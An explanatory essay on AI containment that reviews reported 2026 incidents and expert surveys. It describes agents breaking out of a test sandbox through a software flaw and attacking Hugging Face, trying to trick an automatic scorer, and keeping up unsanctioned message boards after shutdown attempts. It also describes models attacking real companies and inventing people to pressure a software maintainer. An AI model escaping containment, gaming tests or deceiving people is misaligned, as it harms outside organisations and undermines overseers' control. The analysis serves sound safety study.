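# Why domain experts disagree about AI containment and what evidence could settle it

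## Containment and the engineers who are asked about it

AI containment means using technical controls outside the model to keep an AI system's actions and data within limits its operator sets. Computer scientists have studied versions of the problem for half a century. Containment reached the general news in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Computer security professionals drew opposite conclusions from the disclosure.

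Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, which evaluates new AI models from a cybersecurity standpoint. In the news report *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), Ladish took the incident as a sign that "we don't know how to reliably control these models". Ladish said the models had understood that OpenAI did not want them to leave, and they left anyway. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, looked instead at the test environment, telling the technology news site The Stack that OpenAI's report raised many questions about how its sandbox procedure worked and who had designed it. A writer for WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, blamed the incident on a human failure to control the agents rather than on a rogue agent.

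Ladish was talking about the model and Keirstead about the containment around it, so both could be right about what happened in July, but they would expect different things to happen next. If the containment was at fault, a better design should mostly solve the problem. If capable models routinely look for ways out, even well-designed containment will have to withstand persistent attacks from inside.

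The split extended well beyond these three. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* quoted Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who said people had decided to switch off the safeguards and the system had followed its instructions. It also quoted Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, who considered the attack the most autonomous use yet of a language model for cyber operations. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered it the first real case of AI slipping out of its developers' control, while InfoQ (2026) found commentators asking whether "rogue AI" was a marketing line. All of them relied largely on what the companies had chosen to publish. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, warned that outsiders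 could not fully verify the timeline or the narrative.

A general question underlies the dispute over one incident: can engineers build and run an environment that a capable AI agent will not get out of, and how sure can anyone be of the answer? Green (2026), a cryptographer who tries not to work on AI, took up this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* and offered mostly to assess other people's arguments. Most of those arguments depend on a few technical terms.

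### An agent on a rented server

Suppose a small hotel rents a server from a cloud company and runs its booking program there. The program has started crashing, and the owner tells an AI agent to fix it.

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), divides it into the model and the "harness", the software between the model and everything else. The model only produces text. When that text is a command, the harness runs it on the server and passes the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. This loop lets the agent open the program's files, run the program until it crashes, read the error message, download a newer version of some component, change a line and try again. The model usually stays on the AI company's computers,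 and only its commands take effect on the rented server.

So far, nothing prevents one of those commands from opening the guests' payment records in the next folder or sending them somewhere. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to prevent this by limiting the files, tools and networks a program can reach. The hotel's sandbox might allow access only to the booking program's folder, the programming tools and one download site.

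Engineers often build a sandbox out of a container or a virtual machine. The two differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which allocates memory, files and devices to every other program. A container gives the agent its own view of the files and running programs, but the agent's commands still go to the same kernel that serves everything else on the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a layer of software called the hypervisor separates it from the real computer it runs on. A serious fault in a shared kernel can therefore affect every container on the machine, whereas an agent that compromised its virtual machine's kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor. A container can also run inside a virtual machine. The hotel's rented server is probably already a virtual machine, one of many on the same physical computer, and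 the owner may put the agent in a container inside it.

An air-gapped computer has no network connection to the outside. The rented server cannot be air-gapped, because the owner reaches it over the internet. To use an air gap, the owner would need to move the booking program to a computer in a locked room, install a model there that can run without a connection, and carry in each new component by hand. The agent could probably still fix the program, but few hotels would go to the trouble. In containment generally, a tighter limit is nearly always available, but it nearly always makes the agent less useful.

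### The three professions

Systems engineers build the operating systems, hypervisors and containers that isolate software, and the sandboxes that combine them. OpenAI engineers described considering AppContainer, an isolation feature that comes with Windows, when they built a Windows sandbox for Codex, the company's coding agent. They liked that the operating system enforced AppContainer's boundary. But Microsoft designed it for apps whose needs a developer can list in advance, and Codex uses shells, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs the agent picks as it works. The engineers concluded that AppContainer provided strong isolation for a much narrower kind of work. A systems engineer who says containment is hard may therefore trust the isolation itself, and mean that nobody can specify in advance what access the agent will need.

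Hardware engineers design the chips and machines that software runs on. The processor blocks one program from reading another's memory, and hypervisors rely on it in the same way to keep virtual machines apart. A flaw in the chip is therefore also a flaw in the software boundaries that depend on it, and a company can release a corrected program far sooner than a corrected processor. Some researchers work on both hardware and software. Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that the Harvard group had published a paper in 2025 on new kinds of software and hardware to make sandbox escapes more difficult, and that some people at the time had said the group was guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality".

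Many security engineers, who test systems for weaknesses, defend them, and respond to break-ins, saw little in July that was new to their trade. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommended isolating whatever executes code and monitoring the credentials that attackers use to turn a first foothold into a breach. Its writer described these lessons as older than the headline, but considered the operator's speed and autonomy new.

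Job titles only roughly predict what someone will argue. Daniel Alabi is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, but his criticism of OpenAI was about judgement rather than machines. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's mistake was to judge the model's intent only once, at the start of the test. Because a long task creates new risks as it goes on, he wanted each change to prompt a fresh look at what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether it should continue. Still, some disagreement between professions would remain even if everyone reasoned perfectly, because they see different cases. Designers know how a boundary behaves when everything is set up as intended, while investigators almost always arrive after something was set up differently.

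### From a confined program to an agent with tools

The technical problem is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the task of confining a program while it runs, so that it can pass information only to the program that called it. Users of shared computers often want to run someone else's program on private data, and that program may be useful but written to leak the data. Lampson used examples to mark the limits of the problem, then gave necessary conditions for a solution, with an informal argument for each. A system that violates any of these conditions fails to confine the program, but meeting them all proves confinement only if the list is complete. The note also introduced the computer security term "covert channel" for a path that carries information although it was not built for communication.

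Lampson's confinement problem is narrower than containment as people now use the word, because it concerns only information getting out. A hotel's agent would violate confinement by sending the guest list to a stranger but not by deleting it, though the owner would hardly call an agent that deleted the list contained.

A separate discussion began among people who worried about AI far more intelligent than any human. A common reply was that such a system could be kept in a sealed computer and talk to its keepers through a text screen. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, answered with a role-playing game known as the AI-box experiment. Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win by refusing to open the box. Yudkowsky reported that the first two gatekeepers let the AI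 out. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers, and two games with self-selected volunteers are very weak evidence. The games were meant to dramatise the argument that a sealed system is no more secure than the person who can open it, and that argument does not depend on their results.

Both sides of that debate mostly assumed that the technical barriers would hold, and argued about whether an AI could persuade the person guarding it to let it out. Agents with real tools have changed this. The agent on the rented server doesn't need to persuade anyone to connect it to a network, because its owner did so on the first day and also gave it permission to run commands and change files. The practical questions became how much access to give an agent and what happens when something goes wrong.

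Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) shows how quickly the answer can move. In May 2026 the company wrote that a year earlier it would have rejected out of hand the idea of giving its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. Anthropic splits the risk into two components, how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Better safeguards and training have pushed the first down, in its account, while the second grows with every increase in capability and access. The two components multiply. If failures become ten times rarer and the worst of them twenty times more costly, the expected damage from that kind of failure has doubled, even though the record of incidents looks better than before. Anthropic also counts the cost of *not* deploying agents, which rises as they become able to do the work of a person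 or a team. (It sells the agents in question, so it has an interest in that side of the scale, but the hotel owner with the crashing program would probably agree.)

### What it takes to put a probability on an escape

Engineers often say that "escape is feasible" or that "containment is feasible", but neither claim can be checked. The first is true if an agent could get out even once, from any environment, at any time in the future, so years without an escape don't count against it. An escape doesn't refute the second, because its defender can reply that a better sandbox would have contained the agent. Both claims can be true at once, and someone who believes the first may expect the same things to happen next year as someone who believes the second.

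Giving a probability makes an engineer's view explicit. Someone who assigns a 5% probability to many separate events should see about one in twenty of them happen. But the number has no meaning until the speaker has stated the event, the period and the conditions. For the hotel, engineers could estimate the probability that, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, the agent opens a network connection that the owner's written rules forbid. The conditions could be that the agent works in a virtual machine whose security updates are never more than thirty days old and whose network rules a second person has checked. If one engineer then says 1% and another says 20%, they disagree about the world. One year at one hotel would not settle the disagreement, because an event with a 20% probability fails to happen four times out of five, but a year at a few hundred such hotels would come close.

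The period matters mainly because it determines how many jobs the agent does. If the agent has a chance *p* of getting out during each job, and the jobs are independent, the chance that it gets out at least once in *n* jobs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 100,000, the chance over a year is 0.1% for a hotel that gives its agent a hundred jobs, and 63% for a cloud company whose customers run 100,000. An engineer thinking of the hotel and one thinking of the cloud company could therefore seem to disagree while holding the same belief about *p*.

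Independence is a strong assumption. All the jobs may run behind copies of one boundary, and the one in 100,000 may be the chance that this boundary has a flaw every agent would find. The risk for the year would then stay at one in 100,000 however many jobs there are, but a failure would affect every customer at once.

Engineers most often leave out the conditions. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) reported a security firm's verdict that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not contain a modern agent with hacking skills. This is much better than "feasible" because it names a kind of boundary and a kind of agent, although it gives no time period or number. It also doesn't cover a virtual machine hardened for the purpose or a computer behind an air gap. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argued that the real problem arises earlier, because people can't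 tell a good sandbox from a bad one. If that is correct, an operator may state the conditions carefully and still be wrong about whether they hold.

An engineer's estimate of the chance that an agent escapes a sandbox can depend heavily on whether the engineer assumes the sandbox is configured correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one sandbox in twenty is misconfigured, meaning that it does not forbid what its operator believes it forbids, and that over a year agents escape from 40% of the misconfigured sandboxes and 1% of the sound ones. If nothing else is known about a sandbox, the probability of escape is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3%. An engineer who designs sandboxes might answer 1% and an engineer who investigates breaches might answer 3% without disagreeing about any fact in the example. The designer assumes a sound sandbox, while the investigator includes the chance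 of misconfiguration, which accounts for about two thirds of the 3%.

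## Different events that are called "AI escape"

Engineers who agree on every condition may still be estimating the chances of different things, because people use "escape" for events that have little in common. In the two weeks or so after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta each reported that agents under test had also acted against outsiders. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* to people lumping the four cases together, because the failures differed. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. Anthropic's and Meta's agents were connected to the internet by mistake, and AISI connected its agents on purpose.

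Martin's distinction covers three events. Three others, which would be worse, also go by the name of escape.

### Six events

The hotel's agent, which repairs a booking program inside a sandbox, can illustrate most of them.

1. Out-of-scope action. The agent uses access that its operator gave it, but for something outside its task. The hotel owner lets it send email so that it can ask the makers of the booking program for help, and it writes to them posing as the owner's lawyer.
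2. Misconfigured boundary. The agent reaches something that the operator wrongly believed the boundary forbade. The owner thinks the sandbox allows one download site, but a mistake in the network rules has left the whole internet open.
3. Broken boundary. The owner has set the rules correctly, and the agent gets past them by exploiting a flaw in the software or hardware that enforces them.
4. Rogue deployment. Agents run on their own inside the AI company, without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.
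5. Copied weights. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leave the company without its permission, and the model runs somewhere else.
6. Lasting loss of control. People try to stop or correct the agents and cannot.

An out-of-scope action, a misconfigured boundary and a broken boundary differ in whether the boundary forbade what the agent did and whether the operator believed it did. With an out-of-scope action, the boundary didn't forbid the action and the operator didn't believe it did. With a misconfigured boundary, the operator wrongly believed the action was forbidden. A broken boundary did forbid the action but failed to prevent it.

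In the fourth combination, the boundary forbids something the operator thinks it allows. This can be dangerous, because an agent that can't do its job may try to get past the boundary. The earliest event in OpenAI's account of its own incident was of this kind. On 8 May 2026, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required files on the internet, which its sandbox did not let it reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to get internet access by attacking one of the few services it could use. That attempt failed, but later ones succeeded.

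The other three events concern where a model runs and who can stop it. An agent can act out of scope or pass a boundary while its model stays on the AI company's computers. The company can then stop it by switching the model off, but only until someone else holds the weights. The events also don't have to happen in order, since a human thief could copy the weights without any agent being involved. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposed sorting possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. An agent with legitimate control of a payment system, for example, could do enormous damage without one, while staying within the systems it is authorized to use.

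*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) divides these events differently, into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Sourbut worried that people who use phrases like "rogue AI" loosely misunderstand each other. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's system, so it concerns the victim's boundary. The list of six leaves it out because an agent can break into a stranger's computer after passing its own boundary in any way, or without passing it at all. Breaking out covers both a misconfigured and a broken boundary. Full escape is closest to copied weights, and insider infiltration is closest to a rogue deployment. On 9 October, Sourbut judged that breaking in and breaking out had already happened, and that the other two were still hypothetical but perhaps close.

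Four types may well be enough for a general reader. But much of what engineers disagree about in containment disputes is whether a boundary was misconfigured or broken, because an operator can fix a misconfigured boundary by correcting the settings but may need to redesign the sandbox to fix a broken one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an isolated environment. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour.

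On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test, and mainly wanted to learn how its automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. News reports had often described the attack as a search for the answers.

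According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI said its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

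Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a worried customer. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and it announced this on 21 July. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had been unaware of the breach for about a week.

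This was a broken boundary. OpenAI's network controls at first blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got past them by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The incident also included an out-of-scope action, the first message board. Agents began leaving messages for one another there in May, using credentials that OpenAI had given them and without exploiting any flaw.

Whether the boundary was sound is also debatable. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed instances of this around then. In late June agents took administrator control of an internal software service. An alert on 27 June led staff to the activity, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents then got out through a separate flaw. People who judge a boundary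 by its written rules will call this one sound, but that probably won't satisfy anyone who expects an operator to learn from two earlier failures.

On 19 July, separately from the Hugging Face attack, agents exploited a publicly known flaw. A definition of a sound boundary therefore has to include a deadline for installing fixes. Without one, an engineer can always reclassify a broken boundary as a misconfigured one.

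The closest event so far to a rogue deployment happened the same day, when agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. Responders later shut down six groups of containers there and removed 22 administrator accounts, all created by models. The agents could evidently start programs inside the company. But a rogue deployment would also need an *agent* running in those containers, and the agents OpenAI described were ones it had launched itself. Staff knew that the test was running but not what it had turned into, and a stricter reader might say that this already fails the "knowledge" part of the definition.

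The models sent instructions to Hugging Face's machines remotely but never moved there themselves, and OpenAI could stop them once it tried. It reported shutting down the workloads of the main model's family by 23 July, then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) uses "loss of control" for episodes like this one, in which people temporarily lost control and then regained it. OpenAI lacked control for about twelve days, mostly because nobody had noticed, but partly because some of its attempts to stop the agents failed. After OpenAI deleted the first message board and revoked the credentials, agents built another message board.

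Most of this relies on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the events in May or the compromise of OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues said that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

### Anthropic's and Meta's misconfigured tests

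OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents across six runs. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but the test environment, from an outside company called Irregular, was connected. Neither company knew this.

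The incidents involved three versions of Claude. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and over four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

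In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and brought the total to seven runs. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million were reviewed a second time, found nothing else as severe.

All four incidents involved a misconfigured boundary. In July, Anthropic stated that in the three it then knew of, Claude had neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. It considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's reasoning treated the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic's view of the model had changed by September, when it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from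 points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The label "misconfigured boundary" describes the state of the sandbox, but doesn't establish who or what was at fault. A model in that same sandbox could have stopped at the first sign of a real company, or never stopped.

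On 5 August, Meta disclosed an apparently very similar incident, in which a model had gained internet access during a test and broken into another organisation's systems. A letter to the company from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta attributed the access to a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had supplied Anthropic's tests. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular's spokesperson called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. If so, a single mistake may have caused all five incidents at the two AI companies.

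### The UK test, where the internet was open on purpose

AISI, a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its own account, *Incident Report* (2026), on 4 August. The report describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. The agents had internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse.

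In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes the other 17 to Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed odd network traffic on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

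AISI said that nothing had escaped. The agents stayed inside their virtual machines and none tried to break out. They reached the internet over a connection that AISI had opened for them, so there was no boundary between them and the maintainer that could be misconfigured or broken. Willison (2026), a software engineer, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on AISI as the party that opened the connection.

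There is also a reasonable case that containment plainly failed. AISI wanted agents to attack only the simulated network, and they went past that limit because nothing technical enforced the limit that mattered. AISI's response partly supports this reading. It promised finer controls on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, which are both containment measures. It also admitted that it had not revisited its decision to allow open access quickly enough as models improved.

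Still, the UK case was an out-of-scope action, not an "escape". AISI hadn't tried to contain this kind of action, and Lampson would not have called a program with an open internet connection confined. But that label depends on how AISI arranged the test, and it doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have respected a closed boundary.

The case also shows that an agent's scope can be unclear. AISI acknowledged that nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed. That might partly excuse a human contractor, though probably not for inventing people to deceive a stranger. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. An observer can check whether an agent passed a boundary by reading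 the network rules and the logs. Because AISI's scope was partly unwritten, it is harder to check whether the agents acted outside it.

It is still unclear how the model understood its situation. In October AISI (2026) examined the incident as a failure of alignment as well as of the test environment. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. These findings make it hard to treat the model's claims about simulation as an innocent mistake, but they don't establish what, if anything, it believed.

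### Which events have occurred

More OpenAI incidents came to light after July. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported another case of OpenAI's models hacking companies in the same week as AISI's announcement. Kapoor and Narayanan mention agents that exchanged messages on an old wiki despite restrictions on doing so, and others that attacked a software repository. In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had accessed outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that nothing appeared to have restricted those agents from accessing them. If that is correct, these were out-of-scope actions if OpenAI knew there was no restriction, and cases of a misconfigured boundary if it thought there was one. Higgins relied on the wording of a post by OpenAI's chief executive, which is not enough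 evidence to decide between the two, so the table leaves these later cases out.

| Event | Cases reported in 2026 | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope action | AISI: 10 of 122 runs, 25–28 July; OpenAI: agents' first message board, from May | Whether an unwritten scope counts; what the agents' reasoning reveals about whether they recognised real targets |
| Misconfigured boundary | Anthropic: four incidents in seven runs, the earliest in January; Meta: one incident, disclosed 5 August | How far the models' conduct, and not only the open connection, was at fault |
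| Broken boundary | OpenAI: agents reached the internet from 8 July and attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Whether a boundary was sound after two earlier failures |
| Rogue deployment | None | How close OpenAI's agents came on 19 July |
| Copied weights | None by an agent | How likely it is |
| Lasting loss of control | None | Whether a long delay in noticing should count |

"None" in the table means nobody has reported a case. The affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic missed the January incident for about seven months, so an unreported case is quite possible. An unreported lasting loss of control is less likely, because people would presumably notice it when they tried to end it.

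### How two experts can both be right

CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (27 July 2026) called OpenAI's incident the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment. That still looks right if escaping means breaking a boundary, but if it also includes leaving through a misconfigured one, Claude had already done it in January, although nobody knew. People disagree about the Meta case in the same way. Senator Blunt Rochester's office wrote that the model had gained unauthorised internet access and hacked another organisation on its own, while Irregular's spokesperson denied that there had been a "sandbox escape". Both statements fit the same facts, because a model can hack another organisation without breaking out of a sandbox.

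The confusion is worse in estimates about the future. Suppose two engineers agree on these invented probabilities for a given company next year: a 70% chance of a serious out-of-scope action, a 40% chance that an agent leaves through a misconfigured boundary and a 10% chance that one breaks a sound boundary. Someone asks both how likely an "escape" is. The first engineer counts only the breaking of a sound boundary and answers 10%. The second counts all three events. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 84%. (They probably aren't independent, since a more capable model makes all three more likely, but the answer can't be below 70%.) An audience would think one engineer was a sceptic and the other an alarmist, although they hold the same beliefs about all three events.

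Separating the events can obscure what they have in common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) compares two incidents involving Mythos 5. The internet was open by mistake in Anthropic's own tests and by design in AISI's. These are different events on the list, but the model attacked outsiders in both. Someone who wants to know how the model tends to behave should count them together. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did roughly this when he pointed to agents from several developers taking routes that nobody had authorised. Someone who wants to know whether a well-built sandbox can contain an agent should count neither, because no sandbox forbade what the agent did in either case.

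## What surveys of experts have asked and found

People who fill in a survey separately usually can't discover that they disagree only because they have different events in mind, so the question has to specify the event. Five surveys come closest to the containment dispute. All of them closed before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July 2026, and only one asked people who work on cybersecurity about regaining control of an agent.

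### Regaining control of an agent

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 US national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked in the US government, typically for about ten years, and 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Technology or technology policy was a main area of expertise for 55%, and cybersecurity for 16%, so few were likely to have built a sandbox.

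Forty-two of the 111 respondents answered an optional section on cybersecurity. One question was how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48%, said it "depends entirely on implementation". These percentages add up to 102, which rounding would explain if 40 people answered the question and the researchers rounded "not confident" and "may be impossible" separately before adding them. Even in a random sample of 40, a result of 26% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. The discussion of key findings attributes the figures only to "respondents", so a reader could take them for the views of all 111.

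The question concerns the chance of a lasting loss of control once an AI agent has at least acted out of scope. A respondent could expect agents to leave their sandboxes every week and operators to stop them within the hour, or could expect escapes to be very rare and impossible to reverse. The answers don't show which respondents hold either view.

"Depends entirely on implementation" is also hard to turn into a number. Respondents who gave this answer may have meant something like "95% with a tested shutdown procedure and 30% without one", or they may have been politely declining to answer. Either way, nearly half of the group would not state a level of confidence until someone specified the conditions. They probably weren't assuming that agents are weak, since in the same section 92% judged that agentic systems could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% that such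 systems could match human experts on specific cyber tasks. One respondent wrote, "I don't think AI systems will break security", and expected them instead to exploit gaps that most organisations already have.

The last answers came in one day before Hugging Face's disclosure and six days before OpenAI's, so no respondent could have read about the attack. Mauro (2026) reported in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that Tkeshelashvili stressed this timing at the launch event. Readers could easily mistake the results for a reaction to the incidents, because the institute published them in September alongside a discussion of what had happened. Without a repeat of the survey, nobody can tell whether the events of July changed the minds of respondents who had said it depends.

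### One in three, of what?

A broader question in the main survey was how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. 87% of respondents said 10% or more.

A median of 33% means that at least half of the respondents thought the scenario more likely not to happen. The Institute for Security and Technology has described this result inconsistently. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, treated the median as a share of people, stating that 33% of respondents expected the scenario to occur. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

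The press release also described the scenario as one with no way to regain control, a condition missing from the full report's description. That condition limits the question to a lasting loss of control. Under the full report's description, the roughly twelve days in July when OpenAI lacked control of its agents might also count, as might a slow handover of decisions that nobody ever tries to reverse. None of the six events is a slow handover, but 39% of respondents ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among their top three threats.

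Their other answers suggest that many were thinking of something less severe than a disaster. Only 26% thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050, even though that question covers a much longer period. The median respondent also expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains by 2032, so the respondents' ten-year estimates probably concern future systems at least as much as the agents of 2026.

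The foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. But only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. The majority is 61% of those 56, or about 34 people, which is less than a third of all respondents.

### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also drew on 111 responses, in this case from AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

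Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field found two clusters of opinion. People who expected AI to remain a tool without its own goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field called this the "controllable tool" view. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are correlations between answers, so they don't show that every expert holds one view or the other. Average agreement with several statements was close to the middle of the scale.

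Field also asked participants how well they knew certain terms from AI safety research, including "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

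That may be right, but the data fit other explanations equally well. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers learn the vocabulary as part of the job. Some of the links were also weak. One of the other terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and their opinions barely changed. Reading for a few minutes is very different from knowing a field, but the result doesn't support the idea that exposure to the arguments changes minds.

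Only the statement about turning AIs off bears directly on one of the six events, a lasting loss of control. It gives no time period, and the word "always" makes it so strong that an engineer who expects the off switch to work 999 times in 1,000 ought to disagree with it.

### Probabilities of harm

Other researchers have collected probabilities, but mostly of harm rather than escape. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reported forecasts made between 19 May and 10 June by AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting competitions. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

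This question has a defined event, a threshold and a deadline, but it concerns none of the six events. An agent could do that much damage with access its operator gave it, while the attack on Hugging Face would fall far short of the threshold. Experts also gave even odds that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a probability of roughly 31% by then. That figure is close to the 33% for AI outside human control within ten years, but the similarity is a coincidence, since only the first event requires deaths or enormous losses.

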